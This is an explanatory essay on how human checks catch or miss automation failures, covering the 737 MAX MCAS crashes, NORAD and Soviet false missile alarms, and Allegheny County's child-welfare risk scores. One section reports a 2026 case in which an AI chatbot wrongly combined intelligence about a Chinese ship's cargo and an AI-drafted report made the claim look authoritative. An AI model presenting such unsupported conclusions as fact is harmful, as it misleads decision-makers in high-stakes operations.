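On the Boeing 737 MAX, software moved a flight control by itself, and the pilots were the backup who had to notice and stop it. By contrast, Penda's clinical officers could ignore an alert, and the 38½ tablets at UCSF could not harm the boy until a nurse gave them to him. Missile-warning operators have rejected false alarms by doing nothing, but the 737 MAX pilots had to keep correcting the aircraft while they worked out what was wrong. Two crews lost control. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

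### What MCAS did

The MAX is a 737 with larger engines. In some conditions, the new engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that angle gets too large, the wings stall, or lose lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

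KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, gives two reasons why Boeing needed MCAS. Certification rules do not allow the controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. The MAX also had to handle like earlier 737s so that their pilots could fly it without first needing simulator training.

MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor read much too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when there was no need. Pilots could move the stabiliser back, or trim it, with switches on the control wheel, but this also reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

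Pilots who never touched the trim switches would have faced only one MCAS movement, but those who undid only part of each movement ended up with the nose trimmed further down every time. Boeing at first limited each activation to 0.6° of the stabiliser's possible 4.2° of nose-down movement. It raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speeds, so two uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

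### The layers between a bad sensor and a crash

| Layer | Intended protection | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard classification | Decide how rare a fault must be and how closely to study it | Boeing rated false activation too low to require detailed analysis |
| Second sensor | Reveal a wrong reading from the first | MCAS did not use it |
| Disagreement alert | Show pilots that the sensors differed | It did not work on most aircraft |
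| Manuals and training | Help pilots recognise the fault | Boeing left MCAS out |
| Pilots' procedure | Disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor | It saved one flight of three |
| Certification | Find errors in Boeing's analysis | The regulator accepted the analysis |

Aircraft designers rate possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as major. A major failure is allowed to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a hazardous one must be rarer than once in 10 million. Designers are required to trace how a single fault spreads through a system only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. KNKT thinks doing this for MCAS would have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

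KNKT estimates that the sensor failed about once per million hours on the MAX, which is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too often for a hazardous one. That estimate is based on a single failure in a young fleet. Boeing's records for all 737s show 25 stall warnings during or soon after takeoff, mostly from sensor faults, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. On that record, a single sensor might almost have met the stricter limit, which designers generally meet by using two sensors.

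The disagreement alert should have worked on every MAX, but a subcontractor's software tied it to an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, found that Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning of the defect. Boeing had concluded that the missing alert was not a safety issue and planned to restore it in the next display software update. The alert would also have helped mechanics, because its repair instructions, unlike those for the alerts that did appear, include checking the sensors' values.

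In 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots would not encounter it in normal flying, and that they already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved by itself. In that procedure, pilots flip two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor and then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

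However, a false MCAS activation looked different from the usual "runaway" stabiliser because it stopped and started instead of moving continuously. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the MAX to disable this function while MCAS was operating. The training for pilots moving to the MAX did not cover the runaway procedure again.

The FAA let Boeing employees do part of its certification work. When Boeing raised the MCAS limit to 2.5°, it briefed the FAA's flight-test staff and updated a description of the system, but not the safety assessment for the stabiliser. According to KNKT, the FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore not have known about the change.

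### Three flights with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX that had been losing its speed and altitude readings. The replacement read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. A test after installation should have revealed the error. The engineer did not record the test values, and gave investigators photographs that turned out to show a different aircraft.

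On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake just after takeoff, warning of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. The captain knew about the new sensor. He gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were correct, but the nose kept dropping. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told the captain that the aircraft was diving. After several more nose-down movements, the captain used the cutout switches. He later turned the motor back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight.

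The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure credits the off-duty pilot with recognising the problem and giving the instructions that saved the flight. KNKT credits that pilot with warning about the dive and the captain with diagnosing the problem. In both accounts, the crew had help that two pilots would not normally have, yet still needed 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to find the solution.

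The captain logged three warnings after landing, but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft for flight 610. The captain had also written in a separate electronic report that the speed trim system, which included MCAS, was "running to the wrong direction", but the safety office did not process that report until the next morning, after the aircraft had crashed.

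The crew of flight 610 did not know what had happened the evening before. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept trimming the nose back up but did not tell the first officer how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer took about four minutes to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. When the captain handed over control, the first officer trimmed too little, and the pull on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. Two pilots are supposed to monitor each other, but the captain was absorbed in flying and the first officer in the checklist. The captain's corrections may also have hidden the problem from the first officer until it was too late.

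Nine days later, the FAA ordered new instructions that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators required airlines to give pilots these instructions but did not require formal training.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 59° above the right one's. The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them, but the nose was still trimmed down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. They tried trimming by hand, but it did not work. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so the motor was probably connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The missing manual entry cannot explain both crashes, because this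 crew had information that the Lion Air crew lacked and used the recommended switches.

### How Boeing tested the pilots' response

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined why Boeing had rated false activation as only major. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions Boeing made about pilots: they would readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls; this would not take exceptional skill or strength; they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column; and they would follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

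Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots could feel the column getting heavier and see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause this movement, so the pilots did not face the stall warning or the disagreeing speed and altitude displays that a sensor reading too high also produces. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses.

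In the two-layer formula, the chance of a crash is the chance of a sensor fault times the chance that the crew then fails to recover. Boeing had tested pilots under an easier condition, and two of the three crews that faced the real fault lost the aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail to recover, but they are hard to reconcile with a failure that pilots can readily handle. The required probability analysis in effect sets the crew's chance of failing to zero because, as KNKT points out, it leaves out human error even where the crew is relied on to contain a failure.

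Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would take three seconds to react, in which time MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.81°. Both Lion Air crews did react to the first activation within about three seconds, but by pulling on the column. The captain of flight 610 used the trim switches only after MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds, long enough to move it the full 2.5°. The analysis also assumed that pilots would consistently trim away the force on the column, which the crews did not do.

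Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, on the assumption that pilots would trim out each movement before the next. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing tried the larger 2.5° movement in the simulator. According to one passage, Boeing evaluated it at low speed and rated it minor, but according to another, Boeing simulated only the 0.6° limit.

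The House committee's staff found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation in a simulator, and had judged the outcome "catastrophic". The response time assumed in federal guidance was about four seconds. One pilot's result is weak evidence of the average, but test pilots usually have more skill and technical knowledge than airline pilots, so Boeing had reason to investigate further. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, and the rules did not require it to.

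### One assumption behind several layers

Most of the layers in the table depended on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Boeing rated false activation of MCAS as major because of this assumption, and that rating allowed it to use only one sensor for MCAS and skip the more detailed analysis. Boeing also left MCAS out of the manuals and training because it expected pilots to use a procedure they already knew. That omission made the assumption less likely to be true, since pilots who had never heard of MCAS would need longer to recognise what it was doing.

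The assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, so certification was not a separate check on it either. A reviewer who compared Boeing's analysis with the guidance would have found they matched. This was a common-cause failure, like the wrong order at UCSF, and more reviewers using the same guidance would probably have approved the analysis too.

The disagreement alert failed for a different reason, a flaw in the subcontractor's software. The flaw was a latent condition, harmless until a sensor went wrong. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, but KNKT thinks the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight would probably have logged the alert, and that this would have led mechanics to the faulty sensor.

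Some people at Boeing questioned the design. In 2016, an employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor data. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them properly, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA. This employee was the closest thing to an independent check on the assumption, but worked for Boeing, whose analysis was in question.

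### Judgements on the pilots and the design

KNKT criticised both the aircraft and the people who flew and maintained it. It said the design should not have allowed the situation to arise. It also found that flight 610's pilots had coordinated poorly, and that the first officer's training records already showed difficulty with aircraft handling and checklists. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the report treats Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without other factors, nine in all.

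The House committee's staff blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and management, and weak FAA oversight. They defended the pilots' experience. Each pilot of flight 610 had flown 737s for more than 4,200 hours, and the Ethiopian captain for more than 5,500, although his first officer had only 207.

The Ethiopian investigators named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB and the French accident investigators disagreed, and both published their own comments. The NTSB (2022) said in a news release that it did so because the Ethiopian final report had left its comments out. In those comments, the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time. It added that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four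 months before the crash.

The NTSB's criticism of the crew does not contradict its earlier criticism of Boeing's assumptions. When the NTSB published its 2019 report, its chairman said the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. A crew may be able to recover from a fault and still be unlikely to do so. Accident investigators can ask whether a correct response was available, but a designer who relies on pilots as a backup also has to ask how often ordinary crews will find that response amid several alarms. If the Ethiopian pilots made mistakes, they are evidence about how often the backup fails, and therefore about the design.

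### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree, much as the two-program Airbus wing-control system did. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Boeing also made the disagreement alert work on every MAX, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

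Comparing two sensors does not help if both are wrong in the same way, for example because the same shop calibrated both badly. The limits on MCAS's movement would still protect the aircraft in that case. They also make the pilots' job much easier, because the pilots no longer have to diagnose the fault before its effects build up.

The NTSB had recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce when they assume pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, and to require cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. The FAA and the industry had already reported in a joint study in 2002 that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

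In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA must also approve the individual company employees who do certification work on its behalf. The act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking alerts. Congress later exempted the two MAX models still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add a further check on the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

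## False missile warnings and an AI-written intelligence report

Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, officers who watch for nuclear attack can stop a false alarm by doing nothing. But they have only minutes to decide, and dismissing a real attack would also be a disaster. People rejected false alarms in November 1979 and June 1980, when computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, reported Soviet missiles that did not exist. People also rejected one in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles.

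### How the American warning system worked

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two senators who investigated the June alarms (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives the clearest description of the system. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and radars on the ground picked up the missile itself some minutes later. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. These were the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts.

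A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less. When something looked like a launch, duty officers at the four posts conferred and brought in more senior people if the threat seemed possible.

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
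| Threat assessment | Senior commanders as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president as well | 0 |

None of these events was an attack. Most of the routine conferences dealt with harmless heat sources or changes to the sensors. As with the drug alerts at UCSF, so many false alarms could teach people to ignore a real one. Defense Secretary Harold Brown raised this danger with President Carter in June 1980.

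### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's live warning display showed a simulated Soviet attack of more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, and the computers automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The simulation was part of a software test that, according to U.S. Space Force's *721st msg*, was meant to use an off-line backup system.

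Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that data directly from the sensors did not match the display. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. A threat assessment conference called by the Pentagon's duty officer ruled the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the officers were sceptical from the beginning, partly because tensions with the Soviet Union were low.

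By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for them. Brown had better information, but also a reason to reassure the president.

Early press reports blamed a NORAD employee for loading a training tape by mistake. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain why the test software's output had moved to the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after a four-month investigation that tests could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer was at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for running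 test software, but there was no money for one.

Brown told Carter that a new rule had made a recurrence impossible, because nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days. On 5 March 1980, a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and on 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that officers recognised both errors immediately. A general was monitoring each test, and before the second one the organisers had given all users 72 hours' notice and set up an open voice line. These precautions stopped people from believing the test data, though they did not keep it out of the system. They also create a new risk, since officers expecting test data could mistake a real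 launch for part of the test.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

The June alarms came from a safeguard meant to check that NORAD's lines to the other posts were open. NORAD continually sent the posts messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

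At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board and start their engines. Its officers phoned NORAD, where nobody had seen any missiles. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, explains that NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route, so the false numbers never appeared there. NORAD had no display of the data it was sending out.

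Six minutes after the first alarm, SAC's screen began to show 2,020 land-based missiles. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 more that had supposedly already landed. The officers had reason to disbelieve all this because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. Hart and Goldwater found that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

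The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also triggers precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already ruled out a threat. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

NORAD then changed its software to catch the error and ran the same equipment again, hoping to reproduce the fault. On 6 June the fault returned, the new software failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately declared it had no confidence in the data and switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

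Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, probably received a well-known phone call during the first of these alarms. In a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes, Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, places the call in November 1979. According to Gates, an aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The numbers fit that date better, because SAC's screen showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles that night, whereas a later posting by the National Security Archive gives 1,400 for the November alarm. If Kimball is right, the White House heard the missile counts before it heard that the duty officers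 doubted them.

### Petrov's judgement in September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to advise his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. Soviet ground radars showed no missiles, but they could not have detected any until well after launch. Investigators traced the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

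Petrov had less information to check the warning against than the Americans did. In 1979 and 1980, computer errors produced the false warnings, and officers could check the display against sensors that were working correctly. In Petrov's case the sensor itself was wrong, and the sensor that could contradict it would not be useful until later.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits "only a doubting overnight officer" with preventing a Soviet nuclear launch. This assumes that Petrov's superiors would have accepted the warning and ordered a strike before the radars could contradict it. They might have, but Petrov's job was to assess the warning, not to launch missiles. The story also depends largely on the account he gave years later.

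### Two kinds of sensor and two looks at a screen

Sunlight on clouds can register as a rocket motor on a satellite that detects heat, but radar would show no missile. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and reported dozens of missiles, as Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* recounts, but the moon does not give off the heat of rocket motors. American planners therefore wanted confirmation from both kinds of sensor before treating an attack as real. Hart and Goldwater call this "dual phenomenology", meaning detection by two different physical effects.

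Suppose each kind of sensor falsely reports an attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly every 2,700 years. A second officer looking at the same screen adds far less protection. On 3 June, anyone looking at SAC's display would have seen the same 200 missiles, so a second person might have been more sceptical but would have had no new evidence.

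A second sensor is a useful check only if its data stay separate from the first sensor's all the way to the person who decides. If a satellite and a radar had both reported to SAC only through NORAD's multiplexer, the device with the bad chip, they could have appeared to confirm an attack that neither had detected. The direct line from the sensors to SAC, which bypassed NORAD's equipment, exposed the error.

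Confirming a warning takes time, and a broken sensor could make it impossible. According to the National Security Archive, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack and the older radars about 15, so waiting for the radars could take ten minutes or more. SAC therefore did not wait before sending crews to their bombers, a step it could easily reverse. After the June alarms, its duty officer had new instructions to compare the sensors' data with NORAD's first under most conditions. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, worried about the more dangerous step of launching missiles. He argued that plans to launch while an attack was still on its way, which became part of US policy in the late 1970s, weakened the requirement to confirm the attack first.

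### Did the layers work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people recognized that the machines' information was false and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown had drawn the same lesson from the 1979 alarm. The record supports their account of events. Officers rejected every false warning of attack, usually on several grounds, and nobody came close to ordering a launch.

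Scott Sagan, who later warned that extra guards can make nuclear sites less secure, discussed the alarms in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he thought they were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, and that officials avoided facing these faults by blaming a cheap chip or someone who used the wrong tape. He also thought the outcome could have been worse if the alarms had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

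That coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the unusual apparent path of one led to a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have detected real launches while the display showed false ones, and the officers would have lost their best reason for disbelieving the display.

Safeguards also produced both sets of American alarms. The November alarm came from a test of the warning software, and the June alarms came from messages that checked the lines. Both safeguards were useful, but each could put a false attack on the screen because its data looked the same as a real warning. NORAD later removed the missile counts from the line-check message and added a display of what it was sending. These changes removed a cause of false alarms, which adding another officer to judge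 the alarms would not have done.

The clean record is too short to show that people would always catch such errors. If each of the four threat assessment conferences had a 50% chance of a wrong decision, there would still be a one in 16 chance that all four went right. Even if people failed on 2% of possible threats, there would be about a one in 20 chance of no failures across all 147. After a wrong decision at this stage, the president would still have had to decide whether to launch, but with very little time to discover the mistake.

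Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June after the officers had identified the data as false. They asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. These layers must handle real attacks as well as guard against false alarms, and nobody has seen how well they would perform in a real attack.

Congress's auditors at the GAO were harsher. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, their 1981 report, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers to the task. In testimony four years later, the GAO said US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It put the cost of fixing the chip, test procedures and test facilities at more than $16 million.

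The officers did their job well, and they were also lucky that the false attacks were so unconvincing. They would have had a much harder time recognizing a false alarm if a fault had sent every post the same plausible numbers during a crisis.

### The AI-written report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode that September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), which relies on four unnamed people familiar with what happened. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment.

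Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes CNN's account of how the claim arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command used intelligence about the ship's manifest to question an AI chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write this up as a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made the claim look like ordinary intelligence work.

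The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials called off the operation after they examined the underlying intelligence more closely and discovered the chatbot's mistake. One unnamed source called the report "entirely false", but this depends on the sources' word because CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The same source said the episode "almost started a war", which is one person's opinion about how China would have reacted.

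The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst instead of the chatbot. Both versions could be true, since the analyst may have accepted the chatbot's wrong answer and passed it on. That would be automation bias, and the first person who could have caught the error would instead have given it official standing.

The chatbot interpreted two kinds of intelligence and produced a single conclusion, so a mistake in its reasoning could affect everything it had combined, even if the two sources may have looked like two sensors agreeing. Using AI again to write the report did not add a check, because that step started from the same conclusion. Like a second officer at SAC's screen, everyone who then read the report could question the claim, but the report gave them no separate evidence about the cargo.

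Like the missile-warning officers, the officials who stopped the boarding went back to the original evidence, but they did so much later in the process. NORAD's officers had the sensors' readings on the same boards as the computer's output and could see within a minute that the two disagreed. The false missile counts also looked random, while a claim about one ship's cargo, written in the usual format, had no such obvious sign of error.

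This layer worked as intended, though late, if commanders routinely check the underlying intelligence before a boarding, but the next false report might get further if someone just happened to be suspicious this time. CNN reported that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and that its organisations use different systems and safety procedures. One remedy would be to mark which conclusions came from an AI and attach the supporting evidence, so that readers could check the claim before the aircraft took off.

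## Child-welfare staff working with faulty risk scores

Readers of the AI-written report about the Chinese ship saw only its conclusion. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, get a risk score from a computer, but they can also look up the records behind it and hear from the person who reported the family. A software fault gave some of them wrong scores for well over a year, which let researchers see whether the extra information helped.

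### What the tool predicts and who can overrule it

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener considers whether the county should investigate the family. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but leaves most reports to the county's judgement. The county can harm a family by investigating needlessly, or leave a child in danger by wrongly dismissing a report.

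Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores each report from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that the first version combined the predicted chance that the child would be placed outside the home after an investigation with the predicted chance that someone would report the child again. The tool drew on the family's past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and mental-health services. The screener saw only the highest score for any child in the report.

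*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which the screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate before running the tool. The screener therefore forms a view without seeing the score. A supervisor then reads the report and makes the final decision, using the score as advice.

If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still dismiss the report, but had to document the reasons. Staff could investigate a family with a low score without any such override.

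The rules have since changed. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), reports scoring 18 to 20 now default to an investigation if the household includes a child under 16, and reports scoring 1 to 12 default to dismissal if every child is at least seven. In both cases the screener sees a label instead of the score. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

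### The fault and the experiment it created

Until December 2017, the tool's live database queries sometimes returned zero when the value in a family's records was not zero, so a score could leave out history that was on file. Some inputs also changed later for ordinary reasons, such as when staff identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but a few were far off.

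The fault showed staff wrong scores for real children, which nobody could ethically have done on purpose. Researchers could compare each displayed score with the one the tool should have produced. If staff simply followed the display, they would treat two reports with the same displayed score alike, even if the correct scores differed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues used records from January 2015 to December 2017, which covered the 19 months before the county started using the tool and the 17 months after. They excluded reports without a score, reports the county was legally required to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 reports.

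Staff did pay attention to the tool, and they chose different reports to investigate after it arrived. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%. The share of all reports sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it has resources for.

They did not follow it blindly, however:

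| What the screen displayed | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When reports should have carried the mandatory label, staff investigated them at about the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even if the placement score was more than 12 points too low. Below the top range, they investigated similar shares of reports whether the displayed score was correct or too high. They also investigated most of the reports that carried the mandatory label by mistake.

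The investigators' findings suggest that staff had good reasons to overrule the low scores. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators did not know the scores, so they were not just agreeing with the tool.

### How much automation bias remained

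These results are much more encouraging than those of the mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a revised version of the study, acknowledges that the fault did not affect families at random. It depended partly on what was in a family's records, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways.

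In a regression that adjusted for the correct score, the type of allegation and the individual screener, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. Staff who ignored the displayed score would have treated both groups of reports alike, and staff who followed it would have investigated the reports with low scores less often. Something else about those reports probably worried staff, who might have investigated many of them without suspecting that the score was wrong.

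Fogliato and colleagues also found a slight automation bias in cases where dismissing a report needed a supervisor's approval. A mandatory label shown by mistake roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. When the label was wrongly missing, the odds fell by about a fifth. Some of this may be due to staff's reluctance to ask for an override rather than their trust in the score. The family faces an investigation in either case, but better training in judging scores would reduce only misplaced trust.

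### What the screeners knew that the tool did not

Screeners had information from the call itself, which the tool did not use. One caseworker complained to Cheng and colleagues that the score would not reflect even an allegation that a father had killed the mother in front of the children. Screeners could also open the county's records directly. The fault was in the tool's queries, not the records, so they could still read about a past case that the tool had counted as zero. The nurse at UCSF had no similar way to check the wrong order.

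This made the screeners a separate layer, but only partly, because they and the tool relied on the same county records. A wrong or missing record would have distorted both the score and the screeners' judgment, and the screeners could have discovered the error only from the call.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned to interpret the records before the tool existed. People hired later might depend on the score more. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. Showing the inputs might have helped staff spot the false zeros, or might have convinced them they no longer needed to open the original records. Staff overruled many wrong scores one at a time, yet the fault persisted for 17 months, which shows that catching errors in individual cases does not necessarily reveal that the tool is faulty.

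### Racial disparities with and without the staff

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's real decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the tool decided alone, investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. Their original analysis found that the tool alone would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

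The county then supplied better data, and the researchers repeated the analysis. The percentages below come from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points | Gap first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
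| Tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the tool because, at this cutoff, it would have investigated about 59% of these children, while staff investigated 47%. But a stricter cutoff does not remove the difference. If the tool had investigated only children with the mandatory label, the gap would still have been 11.7 points. In the corrected figures, the staff's gap was almost the same before the tool was introduced. Staff prevented the tool from widening the gap, but there is little sign here that the tool helped them narrow it.

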